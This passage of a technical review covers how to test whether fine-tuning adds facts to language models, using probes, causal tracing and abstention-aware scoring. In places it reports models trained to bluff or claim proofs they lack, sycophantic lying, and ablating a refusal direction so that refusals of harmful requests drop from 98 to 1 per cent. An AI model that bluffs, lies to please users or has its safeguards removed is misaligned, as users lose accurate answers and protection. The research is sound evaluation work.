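Answer style had an even larger effect when Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*). Their reward gave full marks for an exact match and half marks for a longer answer that contained the reference. They scored answers by exact match and by a more lenient method, in which another model first extracted the answer from the response.

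| Test | Gain by exact match | Gain by lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 points | 4.2 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 9.5 points | 2.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

On TriviaQA, about 17 points of the 27-point gain therefore came from giving the answer in the expected form. The gains under lenient scoring were still statistically significant on every test except SimpleQA, including two datasets the model hadn't trained on. Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own successful reasoning raised the lenient TriviaQA score by only 3.7 points.

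It is less clear what improved. The average length of the trained model's reasoning was 107 tokens, up only from 94 before training, and it often named the right answer sooner instead of reasoning more thoroughly. Ma and Hewitt write that the trained model seems to "sometimes just guess more accurately after brief reasoning". They see better-calibrated answers and better reasoning as two ends of a spectrum. Before training, suppressing the reasoning lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent. Running the same test on the trained model would show how much of the gain was in direct recall.

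### Teaching facts that the model did not know

A test on held-out facts can't show whether the model learned the facts in the fine-tuning data. The evaluator has to test those facts too, and check whether the model can still recall a set of facts it knew before fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues did this in 2024 with supervised fine-tuning, varying the share of unknown facts among 6,142 training questions. PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. A simple formula fitted its accuracy on the main test well:

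$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about four points. Accuracy also fell on the seven question types left out of training. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

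This seems to conflict with the finding that questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples are the most useful for reinforcement learning, but the two methods treat such questions differently. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the reference answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a question has no effect until the model produces a right answer itself.

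In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the supervised experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other highly known facts kept out of training. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
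|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | about 93% | 91% |

Self-distillation here means training the model briefly on known facts, freezing a copy, and then penalising the model during later training if its output probabilities move away from the copy's. With self-distillation, accuracy fell 2 points from its peak instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

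Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why teaching a model new facts lowered its accuracy on held-out facts. The model might have learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, it might have run out of room to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To test these explanations, they made up places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. A general habit or a lack of room should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts for names and codes, so the difference suggests interference.

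They explain the difference with a simplified model of memory. When training teaches answer $a$ for a new subject $j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta \, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}_j \rangle \, \langle k_j,\; k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the model's internal representation of a subject, $u$ is the output direction for an answer, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar representations, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random code has much less in common with Milan, so learning its country has little effect.

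The overall score on held-out questions can therefore fall while the model learns thousands of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still store some of the facts it now gets wrong, so an evaluator should sample those questions repeatedly before describing the facts as lost.

How quickly a model learns a fact is another clue to whether it could already recall it. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught the same Llama model 800 codes for signs of disease, the model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the codes it had already given correctly at least once in 50 samples, and 11.4 passes to learn the rest.

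### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model may learn a fact in training and still fail when a test asks for it in another way. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two kinds of learning. They first taught two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, while the other saw it in five forms, including a question and a dialogue. They then taught both copies a new set of capitals using only statements.

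| Request for a new fact | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Of these requests, both copies had seen only the statement form in the top row during training. They had learned the new facts about equally well, but only the copy with varied earlier training could retrieve them in the last two forms. The first copy still scored zero on the list form in the last row after training four times as long on the new facts. Replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state from the statement form raised that score to 96.3 per cent, so the copy had stored the facts.

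The earlier facts didn't have to be true. Varied training with the wrong capitals still led to 64 per cent accuracy on the list form, and training on currencies led to 90 per cent. This may explain how reinforcement learning on some facts can improve answers about others. The training may teach the model a better way to get from a question to stored facts. The effect is probably weaker in large instruction-tuned models, which have already seen many kinds of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60 per cent on the list form without the varied training.

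An evaluator should test each trained fact in its original wording and in several new ones. If the model scores high only in the original wording, it learned the fact but can't reliably recall it when the question is worded differently. If the model begins to recall a held-out fact in just one wording, training may have taught it to answer that kind of request without adding to the facts it stores.

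### Recalling and recognising

Models can often recognise a right answer that they can't produce. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from multiple-choice options.

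Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked this gap during training. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, using ten paraphrases of each. In every model family, the ability to verify a proposed answer developed before the ability to generate it, and this difference was not visible in the training loss. Further training on unrelated facts then sharply reduced the models' ability to generate the answers, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and stayed higher. The models reasoned before answering, so these results don't isolate direct recall.

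A higher score on a multiple-choice test may therefore come from facts that the model still can't recall on an open question. A starting model might also fail to produce an answer in any realistic number of attempts, yet reliably pick it out from plausible alternatives. If fine-tuning then makes the model produce that answer, the answer will count as new under pass@k, although the model had already linked it with the question. Giving the starting model a multiple-choice test would identify such cases.

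That test has to include false answers, because a model that accepts everything would otherwise get full marks. Davidson and colleagues average the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so a model that accepts everything scores only 50 per cent. The choice of false answers matters too. When they retrained their models with a changed answer for each fact, the models generated only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new as correct, which a test with only unrelated false answers would have missed.

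## Looking for knowledge inside the model

A multiple-choice test can show that a starting model had already linked an answer to a question, even if it never produced that answer. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also look for that link in its internal states.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. These numbers can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Researchers can record or overwrite any of these states while the model is running.

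### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a hidden state. To build one that separates true statements from false ones:

1. Collect true and false statements of the same form, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France".
2. Run the model on each statement and record the last token's hidden state, $h$, at a chosen layer.
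3. Subtract the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. This gives a direction, $t$.
4. Score each new statement by how far its hidden state lies along that direction, and check the scores on topics that the training statements did not cover.
5. Apply the starting model's probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Then fit a new probe to the fine-tuned model and compare the two.

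In symbols,

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \sigma(h \cdot t)$$

Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which fits the weights directly to the labels.

### Copying hidden states

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the model may not use it. Causal tracing tests this by changing a hidden state and measuring the effect on the answer:

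1. Run the model on a true statement followed by "This statement is:", and store all the hidden states.
2. Run it on a false statement with the same number of tokens and a different subject.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the stored state from the same layer and position.
4. Record $\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$ for the next token.
5. Repeat for every layer and position. The results form a map of the places where the copied state makes the model accept the false statement.

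Cross-model patching follows the same steps, except that the stored states come from the other checkpoint. Copying states from the starting model into the fine-tuned one tests whether the old representation of a fact still works there. Copying in the other direction tests whether the starting model can use the new representation.

### Base and post-trained models compared

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared each base model with an instruct version and a version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

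In the causal tracing maps, copying mattered at the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 to 0.998, and the correlations for Mistral were similar. The only clear exception was the supervised version of Mistral on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 per cent on false statements, so copying could reveal little.

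The maps agree partly because of the experiment's design. The two statements in a pair differ only in their subject, so the hidden states before the subject are identical and copying them has no effect in any model. Maps can also be highly correlated and still differ a lot at individual tokens. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the Llama maps had a correlation of 0.98 but differed by as much as 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a subject or object token. The maps show that both models process facts in similar places, but the models could still store different facts there.

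Du and colleagues also extracted 100 facts from the fine-tuning data and had a language model write a false version of each. They traced only the pairs in which both versions had the same number of tokens, 55 for Llama and 37 for Mistral, and found equally similar maps. But the extracted facts included well-known ones, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which the base model almost certainly knew already. The test is therefore weak evidence about facts that a model first learns in fine-tuning.

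In cross-model patching, hidden states from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, while the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops new ones. But a new representation need not contain a new fact, because the post-trained model may encode the same fact in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

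The direction separating true from false statements was also similar in both models. The table gives probe accuracy for Llama on each topic, using a probe trained on the other five.

| Topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
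| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the instruct model's own direction did. The same kind of test can detect a direction that post-training has changed, as it did for refusals. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95 per cent.

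### Entropy neurons

A change in confidence might also have a visible internal cause. Entropy neurons are units in the last layer that can flatten or sharpen the next-token probabilities while hardly affecting their order. They work through the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length before the model computes its token scores. An entropy neuron adds a component that has almost no direct effect on those scores, and the rescaling then shrinks everything else. If the added component has length $a$ and is at right angles to the rest of the state, the token scores shrink by a factor of

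$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + a^2}}$$

When $a$ equals the length of $h$, this has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.41. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that suppressing one such neuron in GPT-2 Small reduced entropy by up to 70 per cent in an experiment on repeated text.

Du and colleagues used neuron weights to pick the ten strongest candidates for entropy neurons in each model. Base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of them, with nearly identical weights, so the researchers conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But a neuron with unchanged weights can still respond more strongly if its inputs change. Ruling that out would require comparing how active the neurons are in both versions on the same text.

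### Hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* measures knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers to a question. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one and computes

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The scores can come from the model's outputs or from a probe on its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any output-based score does.

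One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the possible answers these scores:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
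| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones, although it gives "Volvo" only an 8 per cent chance of being right. A perfect $K$ therefore shows only that the ranking is correct, because the probe can still give a right answer a low probability.

The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each of three instruction-tuned models generated 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, and the reference answer was added if it had not appeared. The probe had the highest $K$ for every model and type of question, on average 40 per cent above the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

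On 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2 per cent under a stricter rule, which also required that the model had never generated the right answer in other words.

The way the researchers trained the probe makes the result more convincing. Their examples of right answers were mostly the model's own greedy answers, and their wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. This should have biased the probe towards answers the model readily gives, yet the probe sometimes gave higher scores to answers that had never appeared in the model's output.

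### What a probe can pick up by mistake

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself. For instance, it could learn what record label names typically sound like, and then favour a plausible name that the model had never linked to the artist.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured this effect on logic problems. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. When they removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. For factual questions, the equivalent control is to pair the same answers with a different question of the same type. If the probe still scores the reference answer higher, it is responding to the answer alone.

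Their experiment also shows that much of the knowledge that looks hidden inside a model may be available in its outputs. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. Its score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO", but the size of the gap separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. Fitting a new cut-off for the gap raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

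A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, so a constant shift cancels out. But the choice of output score might explain some of it. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 0.980, and ties count as errors. The difference between the scores for "True" and "False" might have separated the two answers.

Simple statements are also a narrow test of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 8B and 70B Llama base models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in their chat versions. So post-training can preserve the direction for statements about cities while changing how it relates to other kinds of falsehood.

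### Using a fact that was already there

Fine-tuning can improve answers about facts without changing what a probe finds. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models judged the statements poorly until post-training corrected their judgments.

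Laubrock then copied hidden states between checkpoints in four model families. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, where the model uses the statement to produce an answer. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one family. This suggests that post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had. But the probes were trained on negated statements, so they may have learned to apply the "not" themselves, which the base models might not have done.

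### Before and after reinforcement learning

A model can also perform worse after fine-tuning while still distinguishing the cases internally. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a conclusion could be derived from given rules. Training rewarded the model for claiming that it could, even without proof, and in many runs the model made this claim almost every time. In ten such models, a probe fitted before the reinforcement learning still separated derivable from underivable conclusions with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cut-off, however, the probe wrongly classed 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable conclusions as derivable, so an evaluator who looked only at its accuracy would have missed the distinction.

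An old probe can also fail because training has rotated the direction it uses. If the direction rotates by $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two classes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees after distillation or instruction tuning. The old probes, which detected harmful requests rather than facts, worked about as well as before. Checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had internal states almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, so a successful transfer there would have shown very little.

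Reinforcement learning can also have a larger effect. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), GRPO rotated the direction separating reasoning from factual recall until its average cosine with its original direction was about 0.45, or 63 degrees, although the distinction remained readable. The evaluator therefore needs a newly fitted probe as well as the old one.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes without choosing in advance which property to examine. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features from a large dictionary. They used the same dictionary for the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its checkpoints from GRPO training on mathematics. About ten features accounted for most of the change, mainly in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded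 to arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps.

When answers had to be in the required format, adding those features to the starting model's hidden states raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the gain was in formatting. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which suggests some real improvement in reasoning. However, the dictionary was built from the last token of each prompt, so it could miss features that appear only while the model works through a problem.

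Other comparisons also find that fine-tuning reuses existing features and mechanisms more than it creates new ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds that the base model and its fine-tuned versions share most features, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which fine-tuning strengthens or redirects existing mechanisms. A fine-tuned model may still have learned new facts, since it can store them using features it already has.

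### Checking the answers that fine-tuning corrected

An evaluator can combine these methods on the questions that the starting model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right:

1. Give both models the same list for each question, with the right answer and nine plausible wrong ones.
2. Rank the answers by each model's output scores, including the difference between "True" and "False".
3. Rank them again with a probe fitted separately to each model on other facts.
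4. Repeat the test with mismatched questions, and with invented facts that neither model can know.

Suppose the starting model's probe ranks the right answer first, out of ten possible answers, on 60 of 200 corrected questions. Guessing would do this 10 per cent of the time. If the model already favoured the right answer on some questions and the probe guessed on the rest, the model favoured it on about 44. Fine-tuning probably made those answers easier to produce. The other 156 are candidates for new knowledge, and the case for them is stronger if the fine-tuned model's probe ranks their answers first. However, a linear probe at one layer can miss a fact that the starting model stored in another form.

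## Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

The starting model may have declined some of the questions that a fine-tuned model seems to have learned to answer. Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to guess, which raises its accuracy, or more willing to say "I don't know", which reduces its false statements, without changing what the model knows.

Even sharpening can change how often a model declines, because "I don't know" is one of the answers to which the model assigns probability. Suppose a model declines with probability 0.4 and gives each of two wrong names with probability 0.3. Sharpening with $\alpha = 3$ raises the probability of declining to 0.54, so false answers fall from 60 to 46 per cent. If the model had instead given a single wrong name with probability 0.6, the same sharpening would have made false answers more common.

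### Four measures of answering and declining

An evaluator can sort a model's responses into $C$ correct, $W$ wrong and $D$ declined. Suppose two models each know 50 of 100 facts. Model A guesses on the other 50, while model B guesses on 5 and declines 45. The table gives their results if every guess fails, and if one guess in five succeeds.

| Measure | A, no guess right | B, no guess right | A, one in five right | B, one in five right |
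|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $C/(C+W+D)$ | 50% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Attempt rate, $(C+W)/(C+W+D)$ | 100% | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Accuracy when attempting, $C/(C+W)$ | 50% | 91% | 60% | 93% |
| Hallucination rate, $W/(W+D)$ | 100% | 10% | 100% | 8% |

When some guesses are correct, model A's accuracy is nine points higher than model B's, although A knows no more than B. If fine-tuning had turned B into A, an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would mistake this difference for a gain in knowledge.

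The last measure, the hallucination rate, comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined ones, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The rate is always 100 per cent for a model that never declines, however much it knows. It can also rise as a model learns. If model B learned the answers to 40 questions it used to decline and still made five wrong guesses, it would have 90 right answers, 5 wrong and 5 declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 10 to 50 per cent, though it made no more false statements than before.

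### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models recall facts accurately and decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version has 3,000 open questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining.

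*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers the other three models in the table below. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
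|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably 68% or more | 59% | probably 13 to 19% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 4% | 2 to 4% |

The accuracy figures are calculations from other published results. With accuracy $A$, hallucination rate $h$ and net score $N$ all written as fractions, $N = A - h(1-A)$, so

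$$A = \frac{N+h}{1+h}$$

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon has a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 has 48. Argon was outside the top three, so its net score was at most 46, the score of third-placed Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was probably at least the 68 per cent that Fable 5.1 had scored.

Wrong answers would make up 19 per cent of Astra's total at 68 per cent accuracy, and 13 per cent at 78 per cent accuracy.

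Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of the four models and also the lowest accuracy. Its 4 per cent hallucination rate shows that it seldom guesses, but does not measure how many facts it knows. Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

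Knowledge and willingness to answer can also change independently between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The firm has since changed the questions, so the 51 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* covers the first round of results, in which larger models were more accurate but did not have lower hallucination rates.

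Greater caution can also raise a model's overall score. Accuracy on this test makes up 10 per cent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59 to 4 per cent would gain almost three points on the index, even if it gave no more correct answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

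Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring teaches models to bluff. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so declining is never the better choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit.

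They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model had no settled answer, yet it answered every time.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

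which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does will each score best under different penalties, and neither can adapt. Before and after fine-tuning, an evaluator can then ask the same questions at several values of $t$ and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and more accurately, as $t$ rises. A model that attempts nearly as many questions at 0.9 as at 0.5 isn't following the instruction, even if its average hallucination rate has fallen.

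Other researchers have mostly built on this argument. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting calibration alongside existing scores, which they consider compatible with a penalty. This keeps old and new results comparable, but a model with well-calibrated probabilities can still answer when it should decline. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that using language models as judges strengthens the incentive to guess.

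But a penalty doesn't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) observes that attempts that might fail are still useful in work such as coding new features. This counts against Kalai and colleagues' suggestion to add penalties to SWE-bench, a benchmark for software repairs, because running tests often exposes a bad repair.

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely, which also shows that right-or-wrong benchmarks don't force every developer to produce a model that guesses. These benchmarks may still encourage guessing, and the effect is easier to see when the same grading rule is the training reward.

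### Training a model to decline

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards using GRPO. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For declining to answer, the right-or-wrong reward gave −1, while TruthRL's gave 0. Under TruthRL's reward, answering scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent.

The difference between the two rewards matters most when none of the model's responses to a question is right. The right-or-wrong reward then gives declining the same score as a wrong answer, while TruthRL's reward gives declining a higher score. When one of the responses is right, declining scores lower than that response under both rewards.

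The results below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of factual questions, which it answered without documents. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in all 256 samples.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
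| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the model also stopped declining to answer. If it had guessed on the 14.8 per cent of questions it used to decline and got 31 per cent of those right, the gain would have been the same. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model learned or recalled more facts. Telling the original model to answer every question would test this directly.

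TruthRL reduced wrong answers by almost 33 percentage points and right answers by about one. If the original model had declined at random until it attempted as few questions as the TruthRL model, it would have answered only about 19 per cent of all questions correctly. The TruthRL model must therefore have declined mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent.

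Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL improved the models' recognition of what they don't know. But in their results for one of the four tests, taking a majority vote among more samples from the original Llama model produced fewer wrong answers and more declined questions without further training. TruthRL may therefore partly have taught the model to act on uncertainty that was already visible in its answer distribution.

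### Comparing models at equal attempt rates

The TruthRL model attempted 51.5 per cent of questions and the R-Tuning model 53.4 per cent, so their accuracies are almost directly comparable. TruthRL's was clearly better, at 31.0 per cent against 19.9 per cent. R-Tuning's lower accuracy may come partly from worse answers, not only from declining questions it could have answered correctly. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same task also lowered accuracy, to 24.8 per cent.

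Attempt rates seldom match so closely by chance. An evaluator can make them equal as follows:

1. Tell both models to answer every question, even when unsure, and record their accuracy.
2. Measure confidence in each answer in the same way for both models, for example by agreement among samples.
3. Plot each model's risk–coverage curve from that confidence, and compare the curves at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of questions answered.

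If the two models get the same scores at every step, the only thing fine-tuning has changed is when the model answers. If they match in step 1 but the fine-tuned model does better in step 3, it has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A gain in step 1 can't come from greater willingness to answer, but it may come from sharpening or a better format.

For TruthRL, this would mean keeping the 51.5 per cent of answers in which the original Llama model was most confident. If about 60 per cent of those were right, selecting answers by the original model's confidence would have been enough to match the trained model.

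Some models keep declining even when told to answer. In that case, the evaluator can remove the more willing model's least confident answers until both models attempt the same share of questions. Published totals aren't enough for this because they don't show which answers would be removed. If partial answers are ignored, Opus 5.5 attempted about 83 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions and Carbon about 63 per cent. Reducing Opus's attempts to 63 per cent could leave it with correct answers to anywhere from 46 to 63 per cent of all questions. Carbon answered 59 per cent correctly, so either model could be ahead.

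### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

Post-training often leaves a model overconfident, in which case it will answer far more questions than the original model if both answer whenever their confidence exceeds 80 per cent. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and fine-tuning only sharpens it with $\alpha = 4$.

| Questions | Share right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
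|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| 30 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Before fine-tuning, the model answers 40 of the 100 questions and gets 36 right. Afterwards its confidence is above the 80 per cent threshold on every question, so it answers all 100 and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. With the matching penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, its score falls from 20 to −25, although its top answers are the same as before. When both versions answer 40 per cent of the questions, each gets 90 per cent of those right.

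Raising the threshold to about 0.996 would restore the original decisions. The evaluator should use separate questions to choose the threshold that gives each model the desired attempt rate. This works only if the confidence measure can distinguish between values close to 1. With 50 samples per question, all 50 would agree on nearly every question in the top row, but also on about a fifth of those in the middle row, and no threshold could separate the two sets. If the software reports unrounded probabilities for the two options, the evaluator can use those instead.
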